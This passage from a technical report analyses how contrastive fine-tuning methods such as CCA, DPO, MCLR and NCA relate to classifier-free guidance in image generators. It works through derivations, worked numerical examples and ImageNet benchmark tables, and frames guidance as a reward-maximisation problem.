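The substitution comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. DPO's data are pairs of responses to the same prompt $c$, where a person preferred $x_w$ to $x_l$. It assumes that every response has a reward $r$ and that people choose $x_w$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. For a model that balances reward against staying close to its reference, the reward equals $b\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference, which leaves a loss on the model itself:

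$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( b \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - b \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)} \right)$$

CCA keeps DPO's expression for the reward but scores each image-label pair separately instead of comparing two. With $c'$ for a label taken from another image in the batch, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCA}} = -\log \sigma\left( b \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} \right) - \lambda \log \sigma\left( - b \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c')}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c')} \right)$$

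The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatched pairs count. An invented example with $b = 0.02$ shows the loss at work on one image, partway through training:

| | Own label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, reference model | −4,000 | −4,010 |
| Log-likelihood, trained model | −3,980 | −4,210 |
| Log-ratio | 20 | −200 |
| Classifier output r | 0.4 | −4 |
| Loss term before weighting | 0.513 | 0.018 |

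The two models are identical before training, so both outputs are 0 and both terms are 0.693. The total has fallen from 1.39 to 0.53 with $\lambda = 1$, and from 208.6 to 6.0 with $\lambda = 300$.

The gradient of the loss pushes the log-likelihood up under the right label with strength $b(1-\sigma(r))$ and down under the wrong label with strength $\lambda b\,\sigma(r)$. At $\lambda = 300$, the downward push is 300 times as strong as the upward push at the start, but only 13 times as strong at the stage in the table. Once the likelihood under a wrong label is far below the reference model's, $\sigma(r)$ is close to zero and the loss has little further effect on that pair.

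### The missing normaliser

The solution above leaves out the normaliser $Z(c)$. A network that ends in a softmax always produces a normalised distribution, so without a correction it can't reach the solution. Chen and colleagues correct for this with $\lambda$. Weighting the shuffled pairs changes the best classifier output to

$$r(x,c) = \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} - \log \lambda$$

Converted back to the generator, this divides every probability by $\lambda^{1/b}$. The result is properly normalised if $\lambda = Z(c)^{b}$.

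The two-token example used earlier for token-wise CFG shows the effect (this application is original). Its four sequences have conditional probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25 and likelihood ratios 1.8, 0.2, 1 and 1. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.81, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.32. With $\lambda = 1.32$, it is lowest at 0.614, 0.008, 0.189 and 0.189, the tilted target. The first token is then A with probability 0.62, compared with 0.50 under token-wise CFG. Ideal versions of CCA and CFG would therefore differ here, although Chen and colleagues say that both have the same target distribution.

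Strictly, each condition needs its own $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues consider $Z(c)$ too hard to estimate, so they use one value for all classes and tune it like any other training setting. *MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of contrastive training for image generators, emphasises that CCA is theoretically correct only at one particular value of $\lambda$.

For ImageNet, one can work out roughly what that value should be, although the following calculation doesn't appear in either paper. By Bayes' rule,

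$$Z(c)^{1/s} = \frac{1}{p(c)} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{p(x \mid c)}\big[\, p(c \mid x)^s \,\big] \Big)^{1/s}$$

The expectation is an average over the real images of the class, and $1/p(c)$ is 1,000. The right $\lambda$ therefore never exceeds 1,000, and it is close to that when most images are easy to classify. If a perfect classifier is certain about half of the images in a class and gives the other half a probability of 0.5, the right $\lambda$ is 729 at $s = 0.5$, 750 at $s = 1$ and 986 at $s = 50$. In theory, then, $\lambda$ is nearly a constant of the dataset and depends little on the strength of guidance.

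Prompts are a harder case because some are vastly more common than others. The right $\lambda$ varies with $1/p(c)$, so it could differ between prompts by many orders of magnitude, in which case no single value would suit them all. Chen and colleagues tested CCA only on ImageNet classes, although they wanted to simplify models that handle both images and text.

### A nominal guidance scale of 50

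Chen and colleagues set $b = 0.02$ for all their guidance-free models. Since $b = 1/s$, this corresponds to a guidance scale of 50. (The arithmetic and the inferences from it in this subsection are this report's own.) By comparison, the largest LlamaGen has its best FID under CFG at $s = 0.65$, and the CFG curves that Chen and colleagues compare with CCA stop at $s = 3$. In the tilted target at $s = 50$, an image with $p(c \mid x) = 0.9$ would have 0.5% of the weight of one with $p(c \mid x) = 1$.

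Nothing suggests that the trained models reach this target. Each one starts from the reference model and trains for a single pass through ImageNet, about 5,000 updates. Chen and colleagues set the guidance strength through $\lambda$, with values from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model. As they raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 10,000, FID and IS trace a curve similar to the one for CFG between $s = 0$ and $s = 3$. If training converged to the theoretical solution, $\lambda$ wouldn't control guidance strength.

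Most of the tuned values of $\lambda$ are also incompatible with that solution. At $\lambda = 50$, minimizing the loss would require the model to raise the log-likelihood of every clear photograph by $\log(1000/50)/0.02$, or about 150. If the reference model is accurate, no probability distribution can do this, because clear photographs already hold most of the probability. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the model would have to lower the log-likelihood of every image by at least 115, which is also impossible. A real reference model gives real photographs too little probability, so fine-tuning could raise their likelihood somewhat across the board, but that would not be guidance.

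With the wrong $\lambda$, even unlimited training of a normalised model would end in a compromise that in general doesn't match the tilted target at any scale. With 5,000 updates, the outcome also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. The theorem is best read as a description of the direction in which the loss pushes the model, while the training settings determine how far the model moves.

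As the theory predicts, IS rose when Chen and colleagues held $\lambda$ at 1,000 and lowered $b$ from 2 to 0.005, which is equivalent to raising $s$ from 0.5 to 200. But they found $b$ less effective and less predictable than $\lambda$, so they kept it constant. The paper doesn't test convergence directly. One could do so by plotting $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ for many images against a good classifier's estimate of the log likelihood ratio. At the theoretical solution, the points would lie on a line with slope 50.

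### Results on token models

The table gives the FID on ImageNet for all nine models. LlamaGen's images were generated at 384×384 and scaled down to 256×256. The last column shows results for CCA combined with CFG, which Chen and colleagues tried only on LlamaGen.

| Model | Parameters | λ for CCA alone | No guidance | CCA | CFG | CCA and CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-B | 111M | 1,000 | 32.20 | 7.04 | 6.09 | 5.25 |
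| LlamaGen-L | 343M | 300 | 19.07 | 3.43 | 3.08 | 2.72 |
| LlamaGen-XL | 775M | 1,000 | 15.55 | 3.10 | 2.62 | 2.30 |
| LlamaGen-XXL | 1.4B | 1,000 | 14.65 | 3.12 | 2.34 | 2.06 |
| LlamaGen-3B | 3.1B | 500 | 9.38 | 2.69 | 2.18 | 2.28 |
| VAR-d16 | 310M | 50 | 12.00 | 4.03 | 3.36 | – |
| VAR-d20 | 600M | 50 | 8.48 | 3.02 | 2.59 | – |
| VAR-d24 | 1.0B | 100 | 6.20 | 2.63 | 2.11 | – |
| VAR-d30 | 2.0B | 1,000 | 5.25 | 2.54 | 1.92 | – |

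(The paper's text gives 3.41 for LlamaGen-L.) CCA closes most of the gap to CFG on all nine models, but CFG still has the better FID on each. CCA keeps between 81% (VAR-d30) and 98% (LlamaGen-L) of CFG's improvement, and the share is lowest for the largest model in both families. GFT later matched CFG's FID on both LlamaGen-3B and VAR-d30.

CCA does better on IS, scoring higher than CFG on seven of the nine models, with 339 against 244 on LlamaGen-XL. But turning CFG up past its best scale also gives a high IS and a slightly worse FID, so these scores don't show that CCA's images look better.

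Like CFG, CCA makes images more typical and less varied. On LlamaGen-L, precision rose from 0.61 to 0.81 and recall fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The fine-tuned LlamaGen-3B has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.59, almost identical to the 0.81 and 0.58 that Sun and colleagues measured with CFG at $s = 0.65$. At least by these two measures, CCA loses about as much variety as CFG for the same fidelity.

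Fine-tuning takes about 1% as many epochs as pretraining, but by this report's own estimate, the model must generate about ten million images before dropping guidance saves as much computation as one epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet uses. Each training image requires two forward passes through the reference model and two forward and backward passes through the trained one, which together take about as much computation as eight forward passes. One epoch therefore takes the equivalent of about ten million forward passes. An autoregressive model that stores its intermediate results uses about as much computation to generate an image as to run one forward pass over the complete sequence, so dropping guidance saves only about one forward pass per image. Measured in hours, the break-even point comes sooner, because generating tokens one at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

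A model fine-tuned at one value of $\lambda$ has a fixed guidance strength. The ICLR 2025 version of Chen and colleagues' paper adds a LlamaGen-L that takes $\lambda$ as an input, just as Meng and colleagues' distilled student takes the guidance scale. They trained it for three epochs with a random $\lambda$ for each example.

| λ at sampling | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.23 | 153.1 |
| 100 | 4.18 | 218.8 |
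| 300 | 3.59 | 256.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.73 | 277.5 |
| 3,000 | 4.12 | 307.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.33 | 341.2 |

The user can thus trade variety for fidelity with a single pass per token, at a small loss in quality. At $\lambda = 300$, the model trained for that value alone has an FID of 3.43 and an IS of 288.2. IS also rises smoothly past $\lambda = 1{,}000$, where the theoretical solution no longer exists, which again suggests that $\lambda$ mainly controls how strongly training changes the model.

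### Guidance on top of CCA

CFG needs an unconditional prediction that fits the fine-tuned model. To keep one available, Chen and colleagues replace 10% of labels with the null token during CCA training and treat those examples as matched pairs. They also use much gentler settings, with $\lambda = 1$ for every model and $b = 0.1$ for all but LlamaGen-L, which stays at 0.02.

Combining CCA with CFG beats CFG alone by 0.28 to 0.84 FID on the four smaller LlamaGen models, but is worse by 0.10 on LlamaGen-3B. Both samplers make two predictions per token, so on the smaller models CCA improves quality for the same sampling computation. A control given another epoch of ordinary training before CFG would make the comparison stronger.

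CCA and CFG seem to make much of the same correction. Chen and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ lowers the CFG scale that gives the best FID, and that adding CFG to models tuned to work without guidance no longer lowers FID.

### Why DPO failed on the same pairs

CCA takes its reward from DPO. Chen and colleagues also tried DPO's own loss, with matched pairs as the preferred examples and mismatched pairs as the rejected ones. They tested four values of $b$ from 0.01 to 10 and reported the best. They also tried unlikelihood training, which uses no reference model and raises the likelihood of images under their own labels while lowering it under wrong ones.

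| Model | Method | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-L | No fine-tuning | 19.00 | 64.7 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| LlamaGen-L | DPO | 61.69 | 30.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| LlamaGen-L | Unlikelihood | 12.22 | 111.6 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| LlamaGen-L | CCA | 3.43 | 288.2 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| VAR-d24 | No fine-tuning | 6.20 | 154.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| VAR-d24 | DPO | 7.53 | 232.6 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
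| VAR-d24 | Unlikelihood | 5.55 | 165.9 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| VAR-d24 | CCA | 2.63 | 298.8 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

DPO made LlamaGen-L much worse on every metric. On VAR-d24, it raised precision and IS but lowered recall to 0.34, which looks more like the effect of far too much guidance than like a broken model.

Under DPO, the likelihood of the matched pairs fell continuously during training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which depends only on the difference between the preferred and the rejected example, so both likelihoods can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. Researchers have often observed the same problem in language models.

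The choice of pairs probably made it worse (what follows is this report's own analysis). CCA's batches give each image its own label and a shuffled one, so the two sides of a DPO comparison presumably share the image and differ only in the label. For such pairs, the best reward satisfies

$$r(x,c) - r(x,c') = \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} - \log \frac{p(x \mid c')}{p(x)}$$

This determines how the rewards of different labels compare for one image, but not how different images compare. Any function of the image can be added:

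$$r(x,c) = \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} + f(x)$$

A generator must choose between images, so it needs exactly the information that $f$ does not determine. For each label, the probabilities of all images must still add up to one, but on ImageNet this gives only 1,000 constraints on a function of all possible images. The model can therefore shift probability from real photographs to images that never occur in training without increasing the loss.

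For instance, let $b = 0.02$ and suppose that an image's log-likelihood hasn't changed under its own label but has fallen by 300 under a wrong one. The DPO loss is 0.0025. If the two log-likelihoods had instead fallen by 300 and 600, respectively, the DPO loss would be the same, but the matched term in CCA's loss would rise from 0.69 to 6.0. CCA compares each likelihood with the reference model's separately, so its loss discourages both from falling together.

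In ordinary preference data, the two responses share a prompt. Li and colleagues apply DPO to images in the same way, comparing an image of class $c$ with an image of another class, both under label $c$. These comparisons determine the reward up to a function of the label, and normalisation fixes that function. Li and colleagues prove that the ideal solution matches CCA's with the correct $\lambda$, so their version of DPO does not need $\lambda$.

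Li and colleagues dispute the earlier baseline, without saying which detail they consider wrong, and report that DPO consistently matches or exceeds CCA when implemented correctly. They measure quality with a Fréchet distance computed like FID but on features from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. On VAR-d24, one of the two models on which DPO had failed, the distance was 182.12 without fine-tuning, 46.63 with DPO and 46.82 with CCA. This fits the idea that the pairs caused the earlier failure, though a direct test would train one model on both kinds of pairs. A shared image can't fully explain the falling likelihoods, since language models have the same trouble with pairs that share a prompt.

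### Does the method need a reference model?

Unlikelihood training improved both models a little, as long as the weight on the wrong labels was between 0.01 and 0.1. It helped less than CCA, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the frozen reference model is necessary. The reference sets the sigmoid's zero point, which determines when the loss stops pushing a likelihood down. Without the reference, the loss on a wrong label has no lower limit, because the model can always make an unlikely image less likely.

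Later results weaken this conclusion. Li and colleagues' own method, MCLR, maximises

$$\log p_\theta(x \mid c) - \log p_\theta(x \mid c')$$

for an image $x$ with its own label $c$ and a wrong label $c'$. They also describe versions with an added regulariser, but their main results come from this term alone. As Chen and colleagues describe unlikelihood training, the two objectives are identical when the weight on the wrong labels is 1 (an observation that neither paper makes). Yet MCLR brought VAR-d24 to a distance of 44.31, slightly better than CCA.

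Early stopping probably prevents collapse in MCLR. Li and colleagues report each method at its best checkpoint. On one diffusion model, MCLR reached its best score within 1,000 updates, and prolonged training could make the results worse. A reference model and early stopping are therefore two ways to limit the push against wrong labels.

### CCA for diffusion models

Li and colleagues extended CCA to diffusion models by approximating the likelihoods. If the trained model predicts the noise in an image better than the reference model does, it presumably gives the image a higher likelihood:

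$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\, \omega(t)\,\Big( \big\lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}^{c} - \epsilon \big\rVert^2 - \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta^{c} - \epsilon \big\rVert^2 \Big) \Big]$$

Averaging over many noise levels for every training image would be slow, so each update uses a single random noise level inside the sigmoid. This makes the training loss only a bound on the intended loss. Li and colleagues warn that the approximate losses may not have the same solution as the exact ones, because a network trained on denoising errors may not correspond to any valid density.

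The tests used two versions of the diffusion model EDM2, at 64×64 and 512×512 pixels, and a SiT-XL/2 whose training also used features from a pretrained vision network. The table gives the distance in DINOv2 features, where lower is better. VAR-d24 uses exact likelihoods.

| Method | EDM2-S | EDM2-L | SiT-XL/2 | VAR-d24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 95.20 | 67.70 | 184.36 | 182.12 |
| CFG, two passes | 43.75 | 39.86 | 50.23 | 45.08 |
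| CCA | 62.36 | 51.45 | 60.20 | 46.82 |
| DPO, pairs sharing the label | 60.98 | 51.92 | 47.20 | 46.63 |
| MCLR | 52.69 | 42.50 | 45.96 | 44.31 |

CCA kept 99% of CFG's improvement on the token model, but only 93% on SiT and 64% and 58% on the two EDM2 models. The approximation may explain these losses, but MCLR uses the same one and lost much less. Li and colleagues observed that CCA and DPO improved slowly on EDM2 or stalled early. They searched a grid of settings for every method, but they were proposing a rival method and so had less reason to get the best results from CCA. DPO beat CCA on three of the four models and trailed it slightly on EDM2-L, so it is fair to say that DPO "consistently matches" CCA, but not that it "consistently exceeds" it.

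On EDM2-S, $\lambda$ had little effect on CCA's best score. Small values made training smoother, while large ones sometimes gave a slightly higher IS but often led to collapse if training continued. Li and colleagues used $b = 0.001$ in this test, which corresponds to a scale of 1,000. This number is even less meaningful than the 50 for token models, because the weights $\omega(t)$ can rescale the approximate likelihoods arbitrarily. Li and colleagues found $b$ and $\lambda$ hard to tune together, so they recommend DPO over CCA in practice.

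Li and colleagues suggest that contrasting labels helps, even though an exact tilt would hardly change ImageNet, because the pretrained model makes too little use of the label and training against wrong labels corrects that error. They measured the FID between every two of eight classes, first for real images and then for images from the unguided SiT. In all 28 pairs, the generated classes were closer together than the real ones, with an average distance of 249.8 instead of 298.1. CFG at $s = 1$ raised the average to 310.5, and MCLR raised it to 287.7 without guidance. Eight classes are a small sample, but they came from lists of easy and hard classes in earlier work, and the same researchers had already found weak separation in an older diffusion model.

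## In what sense is guidance a reward, and which alignment methods share its solution?

Developers usually align a language model by maximising a reward while keeping the model close to its pretrained version. The tilted target solves the same problem for an image model, with the log-likelihood ratio as the reward. The ideal solutions of DPO, CCA and noise-contrastive alignment all have this form, but the methods differ in the reward and in how the model learns it. The equivalence with alignment holds for the tilted target, but only partly for the images a CFG sampler produces.

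### The reward problem behind the tilted target

Let $q(x)$ be any distribution over images for the condition $c$, and consider the objective

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right] - \frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\big\Vert\, p(x \mid c)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the ordinary conditional distribution, and it weakens as $s$ grows. The divergence is the average of $\log q(x) - \log p(x \mid c)$ under $q$, so all the logarithms can go into one expectation:

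$$J(q) = -\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x \mid c)\,\big(p(x \mid c)/p(x)\big)^{s}}\right] = \frac{1}{s}\Big[\log Z(c) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\big\Vert\, p_s\big)\Big]$$

Only the last divergence depends on $q$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals the tilted target $p_s$, so $p_s$ is the unique maximizer. The maximum value, $\log Z(c)/s$, is also the logarithm of the weight $\lambda$ that CCA would need for an exact solution.

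As an original example, suppose two conditions are equally common. One produces images A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other never produces A.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the condition | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability without it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Solution for s = 1 | 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.077 |
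| Solution for s = 3 | 0.883 | 0.110 | 0.007 |

For $s=1$, multiplying each conditional probability by its likelihood ratio gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing these products by their sum, 1.3, gives the solution. For $s=3$, the products are 3.2, 0.4 and 0.025. The next table compares both solutions with the alternatives.

| Distribution | Expected reward | Divergence | J for s = 1 | J for s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
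| Unchanged | 0.139 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Solution for s = 1 | 0.373 | 0.111 | **0.262** | 0.336 |
| Solution for s = 3 | 0.607 | 0.533 | 0.074 | **0.429** |
| Always image A | 0.693 | 0.916 | −0.223 | 0.388 |

Always generating A gives the highest reward, but the penalty makes it a worse choice at both scales. The expected reward under the tilted target rises with $s$ at a rate equal to the reward's variance. It stops rising once all the images that remain likely have the same ratio.

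### What the reward measures

In the classifier form of the likelihood ratio, the reward is $\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)$, the amount by which the image raises the log-probability of its condition. An image that carries no information about its condition has a reward of zero. On ImageNet, where the ratio can't exceed 1,000, the highest possible reward is about 6.9.

The reward contains no human judgement beyond the labels or captions in the dataset. It also depends on the other conditions. If someone added a second, very similar breed of dog to the dataset, a photograph that could show either breed would get a lower reward.

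A preference reward is learned from people's choices between images or texts for the same prompt. It can favour good composition over bad even when a classifier would identify both images with certainty. But collecting the choices takes work, and a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward.

The two rewards can be combined in one exponent. If $h(x,c)$ is the preference reward and $\alpha$ the weight of its penalty, the solution is

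$$q^*(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\,\exp\left(s \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} + \frac{h(x,c)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose people prefer image B, so that $h/\alpha$ is $\log 4$ for B and zero for A and C. The probabilities of A, B and C are 0.32, 0.64 and 0.04 at $s=1$, and 0.66, 0.33 and 0.005 at $s=3$. A and B are equally likely at $s=2$, and stronger guidance makes A more likely than B despite the preference.

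How a developer combines the rewards also matters (this calculation is original too). If preference tuning changes only the conditional model and the sampler then applies CFG with the old unconditional model, guidance amplifies the preference as well, because the exponent contains $(1+s)\,h/\alpha$. At $s=1$, an exact tilt would give B a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.64.

### What the equivalence requires

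The equivalence assumes exact densities, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that reaches the optimum. Treating CFG as reward maximisation also requires a sampler that draws from the tilted target distribution. Which claims still hold depends on which assumption fails. The arguments and numbers in this subsection are original unless attributed.

If a network's learned densities replace the exact ones, tilting still solves a reward problem, but the reward is now the network's own estimate of the ratio. This estimate may decrease as an image moves away from real data, as it did in the experiments of Karras and colleagues, so the reward can favour image quality as well as how well an image identifies its condition. For diffusion models, tilting may not solve a reward problem, because the learned scores may not correspond to any density.

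If the model can't represent the tilted target, maximising $J$ finds the distribution it can represent with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p_s)$. This divergence heavily penalises images that are improbable under the target, but penalises missing variety less. CCA and distillation have the same ideal solution but minimise other losses, so they can trade off these errors differently and produce visibly different images.

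If training stops early, the nominal scale $s$ no longer describes the trained model. At the starting point, $q = p(x \mid c)$, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so gradient ascent on $J$ begins in the same direction for every $s$. Any model with a higher $J$ than the starting model must still have a higher expected reward, because the penalty can only lower $J$. It is therefore safer to describe CCA's short training runs as raising the expected reward than as reaching a guidance scale of 50.

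If the sampler misses the tilted target, the equivalence can still hold for the noisy images at each step. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (Ramanan and Rajagopalan, 2026) describes CFG as a separate tilted distribution at each noise level. Each of these distributions maximises its own version of $J$, but the finished images need not maximise anything. The earlier examples, including the Gaussian one, where CFG uses the deterministic sampler, show how far the finished images can fall short.

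| | Unguided | CFG | Tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, s = 2: expected reward | 0.097 | 0.284 | 0.222 |
| Gaussian, s = 2: divergence | 0 | 0.318 | 0.097 |
| Gaussian, s = 2: J | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.173 |
| Two tokens, s = 1: expected reward | 0.184 | 0.280 | 0.348 |
| Two tokens, s = 1: divergence | 0 | 0.033 | 0.071 |
| Two tokens, s = 1: J | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.278 |

In the Gaussian example, CFG gets a higher reward than the tilted target, but its divergence from the conditional distribution is more than three times as large. In the token example, CFG moves too little from the conditional distribution. It improves on unguided sampling in both cases, but this isn't guaranteed. At $s=5$, the Gaussian sampler's $J$ is 0.089, lower than without guidance.

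### Learning from explicit rewards

The tilted target is a special case of a standard result about rewards. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from the general problem of maximising an expected reward $r$ minus $\alpha$ times the divergence from a reference model. Its solution is

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\alpha}$$

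Here $c$ is a prompt and $x$ a response. The data contain $K$ responses to each prompt, each with a numerical reward $r_i$ from a person or a model such as GPT-4. DPO would use only which of two responses was better. The new methods convert the rewards into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

For the model's own reward for response $i$, written $r_{\theta,i}$, they use the same log-ratio as DPO and CCA, with coefficient $b$. One method, InfoNCA, trains the model to pick out the best response among the $K$:

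$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_i w_i \log \frac{e^{r_{\theta,i}}}{\sum_j e^{r_{\theta,j}}}$$

With two responses and $\alpha$ close to zero, the better response gets all the weight and this becomes the DPO loss. The other method, NCA, looks at one response at a time and estimates whether it came from the ideal model or the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_i \left[\, w_i \log \sigma(r_{\theta,i}) + \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma(-r_{\theta,i}) \right]$$

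InfoNCA fixes $r_\theta$ only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt, so the likelihoods of all the responses in the data can fall together, as under DPO. NCA also fixes the absolute level of $r_\theta$, whose ideal value is $r/\alpha - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\alpha}]$. For a pair in which only the preferred response has weight, that response's part of the loss is lowest at $r_\theta = \log 2$. With $b=1$, this means that the preferred response's probability has doubled (an original calculation).

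For $b=1$, both methods have the ideal solution given above. If $r$ is the log likelihood ratio and $\alpha = 1/s$, that solution is the tilted target. Applying NCA to images this way would require generating several images per condition and scoring them with a classifier, whereas CCA needs only shuffled labels. In the CCA paper, Chen and colleagues call NCA perhaps the alignment method most similar to theirs, and attribute the differences mainly to how each loss estimates its averages.

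These results are for a seven-billion-parameter language model. MT-bench and AlpacaEval use a language model to judge responses. The last column gives the win rate against ordinary DPO.

| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs per prompt | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
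| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA has the best scores on both benchmarks. NCA wins most often in direct comparisons against DPO, but it is slightly worse on AlpacaEval. DPO with three pairs wins almost as often as NCA, so much of the gain in direct comparisons may come from using more of the responses rather than from the reward values. On preference data without explicit rewards, Chen and colleagues report that NCA keeps the preferred responses from becoming less likely and clearly beats DPO in mathematics and coding.

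### Guidance as policy improvement

Guidance can also serve as a method of reinforcement learning. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, use a diffusion model as a policy, which gives the probability $\hat\pi(a \mid y)$ of each action $a$ in a state $y$. The advantage $A(y,a)$ is the extra future reward the agent can expect from taking action $a$ once instead of following its usual policy. Their improved policy is

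$$\pi(a \mid y) \;\propto\; \hat\pi(a \mid y)\, f\big(A(y,a)\big)^{1+s}$$

The exponent is $1+s$ because the starting point is the unconditional policy. If $f$ is the exponential function, the resulting policy solves a reward problem with a divergence penalty of weight $1/(1+s)$.

Frans and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's whenever $f$ is non-negative and never decreases. Such a function gives actions with a higher advantage at least as much weight as those with a lower one, so the average advantage can't fall in any state. A standard theorem then extends this result from a single action to all of the agent's future actions.

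The theorem compares the guided policy only with the original policy, not with guided policies at other scales. The average advantage rises with $s$, but it is defined for an agent that returns to the original policy after one action. An agent that always follows the guided policy could therefore do worse at a higher scale (this argument is original to this report). The proof also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the reweighted policy, which CFG doesn't generally provide.

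In practice, Frans and colleagues label each action in the data as good or bad, drop the label in 10% of training examples, and apply CFG towards the "good" label. In one set of experiments, an action is good if its estimated advantage is at least zero. Then $f$ is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing and the ideal policy is the same at every guidance scale. They acknowledge this, yet found that changing the scale could still improve performance. As with image classes that never overlap, the benefit must come from sampling distortions or from correcting network errors.

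They compared this method with other ways to extract a policy from the same estimates of future reward. It had or tied for the best average on 13 of 17 simulated control tasks, but each task had only four training runs, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. They also chose the best scale for each task from a set that included $s=0$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance.

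The experiments with goals do isolate it. The policy learns to imitate recorded actions, given a state $g$ that the agent later reached. The guidance reward is then

$$\log \frac{\hat\pi(a \mid y, g)}{\hat\pi(a \mid y)} = \log p(g \mid y,a) - \log p(g \mid y)$$

Here $p(g \mid y, a)$ is the probability of reaching the goal after the action, so an action that strongly identifies the goal is likely to lead there. Guidance rewards what the user wants in this case because the condition is the desired outcome. The same isn't true of an image label, since an image can identify its class perfectly and still be ugly.

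The table gives average success rates, calculated here from the published results for each task. The two-level policies choose intermediate goals before choosing actions.

| Policy | Tasks | Success at s = 0 | Success at s = 2 | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level | 17 | 19.4% | 24.4% | 13 / 2 |
| Single-level, camera images | 7 | 10.0% | 16.9% | 4 / 1 |
| Two-level | 17 | 27.9% | 40.6% | 15 / 1 |

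Frans and colleagues used $s=2$ for every task rather than tuning the scale for each one. The simulator also measures success independently of the policy, so these results are stronger evidence than a rising Inception Score. Performance generally rose with the scale but sometimes fell beyond a certain point, probably because the actions moved too far from the training data. All the experiments were in simulation.

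### Reinforcement learning without CFG

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, fine-tune a diffusion model on its own images with external rewards, and use CFG in neither training nor sampling. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of images, 24 in their experiments. The program scores each image relative to the group's average and converts the score to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the image counts as good. It then adds noise to the image, as in ordinary training, and minimises

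$$r\,\big\lVert v_\theta^{+} - v \big\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\big\lVert v_\theta^{-} - v \big\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the true velocity and

$$v_\theta^{+} = (1-m)\,v_{\text{old}} + m\,v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^{-} = (1+m)\,v_{\text{old}} - m\,v_\theta$$

The old model $v_{\text{old}}$ generated the images and stays fixed during the update. The paper calls the coefficient $m$ "β". GFT inspired the mixture $v_\theta^{+}$, which uses the old model in place of the unconditional prediction. For good images, training fits the mixture to the true velocity. For bad images, it fits the mixture's reflection on the other side of $v_{\text{old}}$, which moves $v_\theta$ away from those images.

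Let $a(x_t)$ be the probability that a noisy image came from a good one, and $v^{\text{good}}$ the velocity of an exact model of the good images. With unlimited data and capacity, the solution is

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2}{m}\,a(x_t)\,\big(v^{\text{good}} - v_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Zheng and colleagues present this as a form of guidance built into the model. An original calculation connects it to the reward problem. The difference between the good and the old score is $\nabla \log a(x_t)$, and multiplying it by $a(x_t)$ gives $\nabla a(x_t)$. The solution is therefore the score of

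$$p_{\text{old},t}(x_t)\,\exp\left(\frac{2}{m}\,a(x_t)\right)$$

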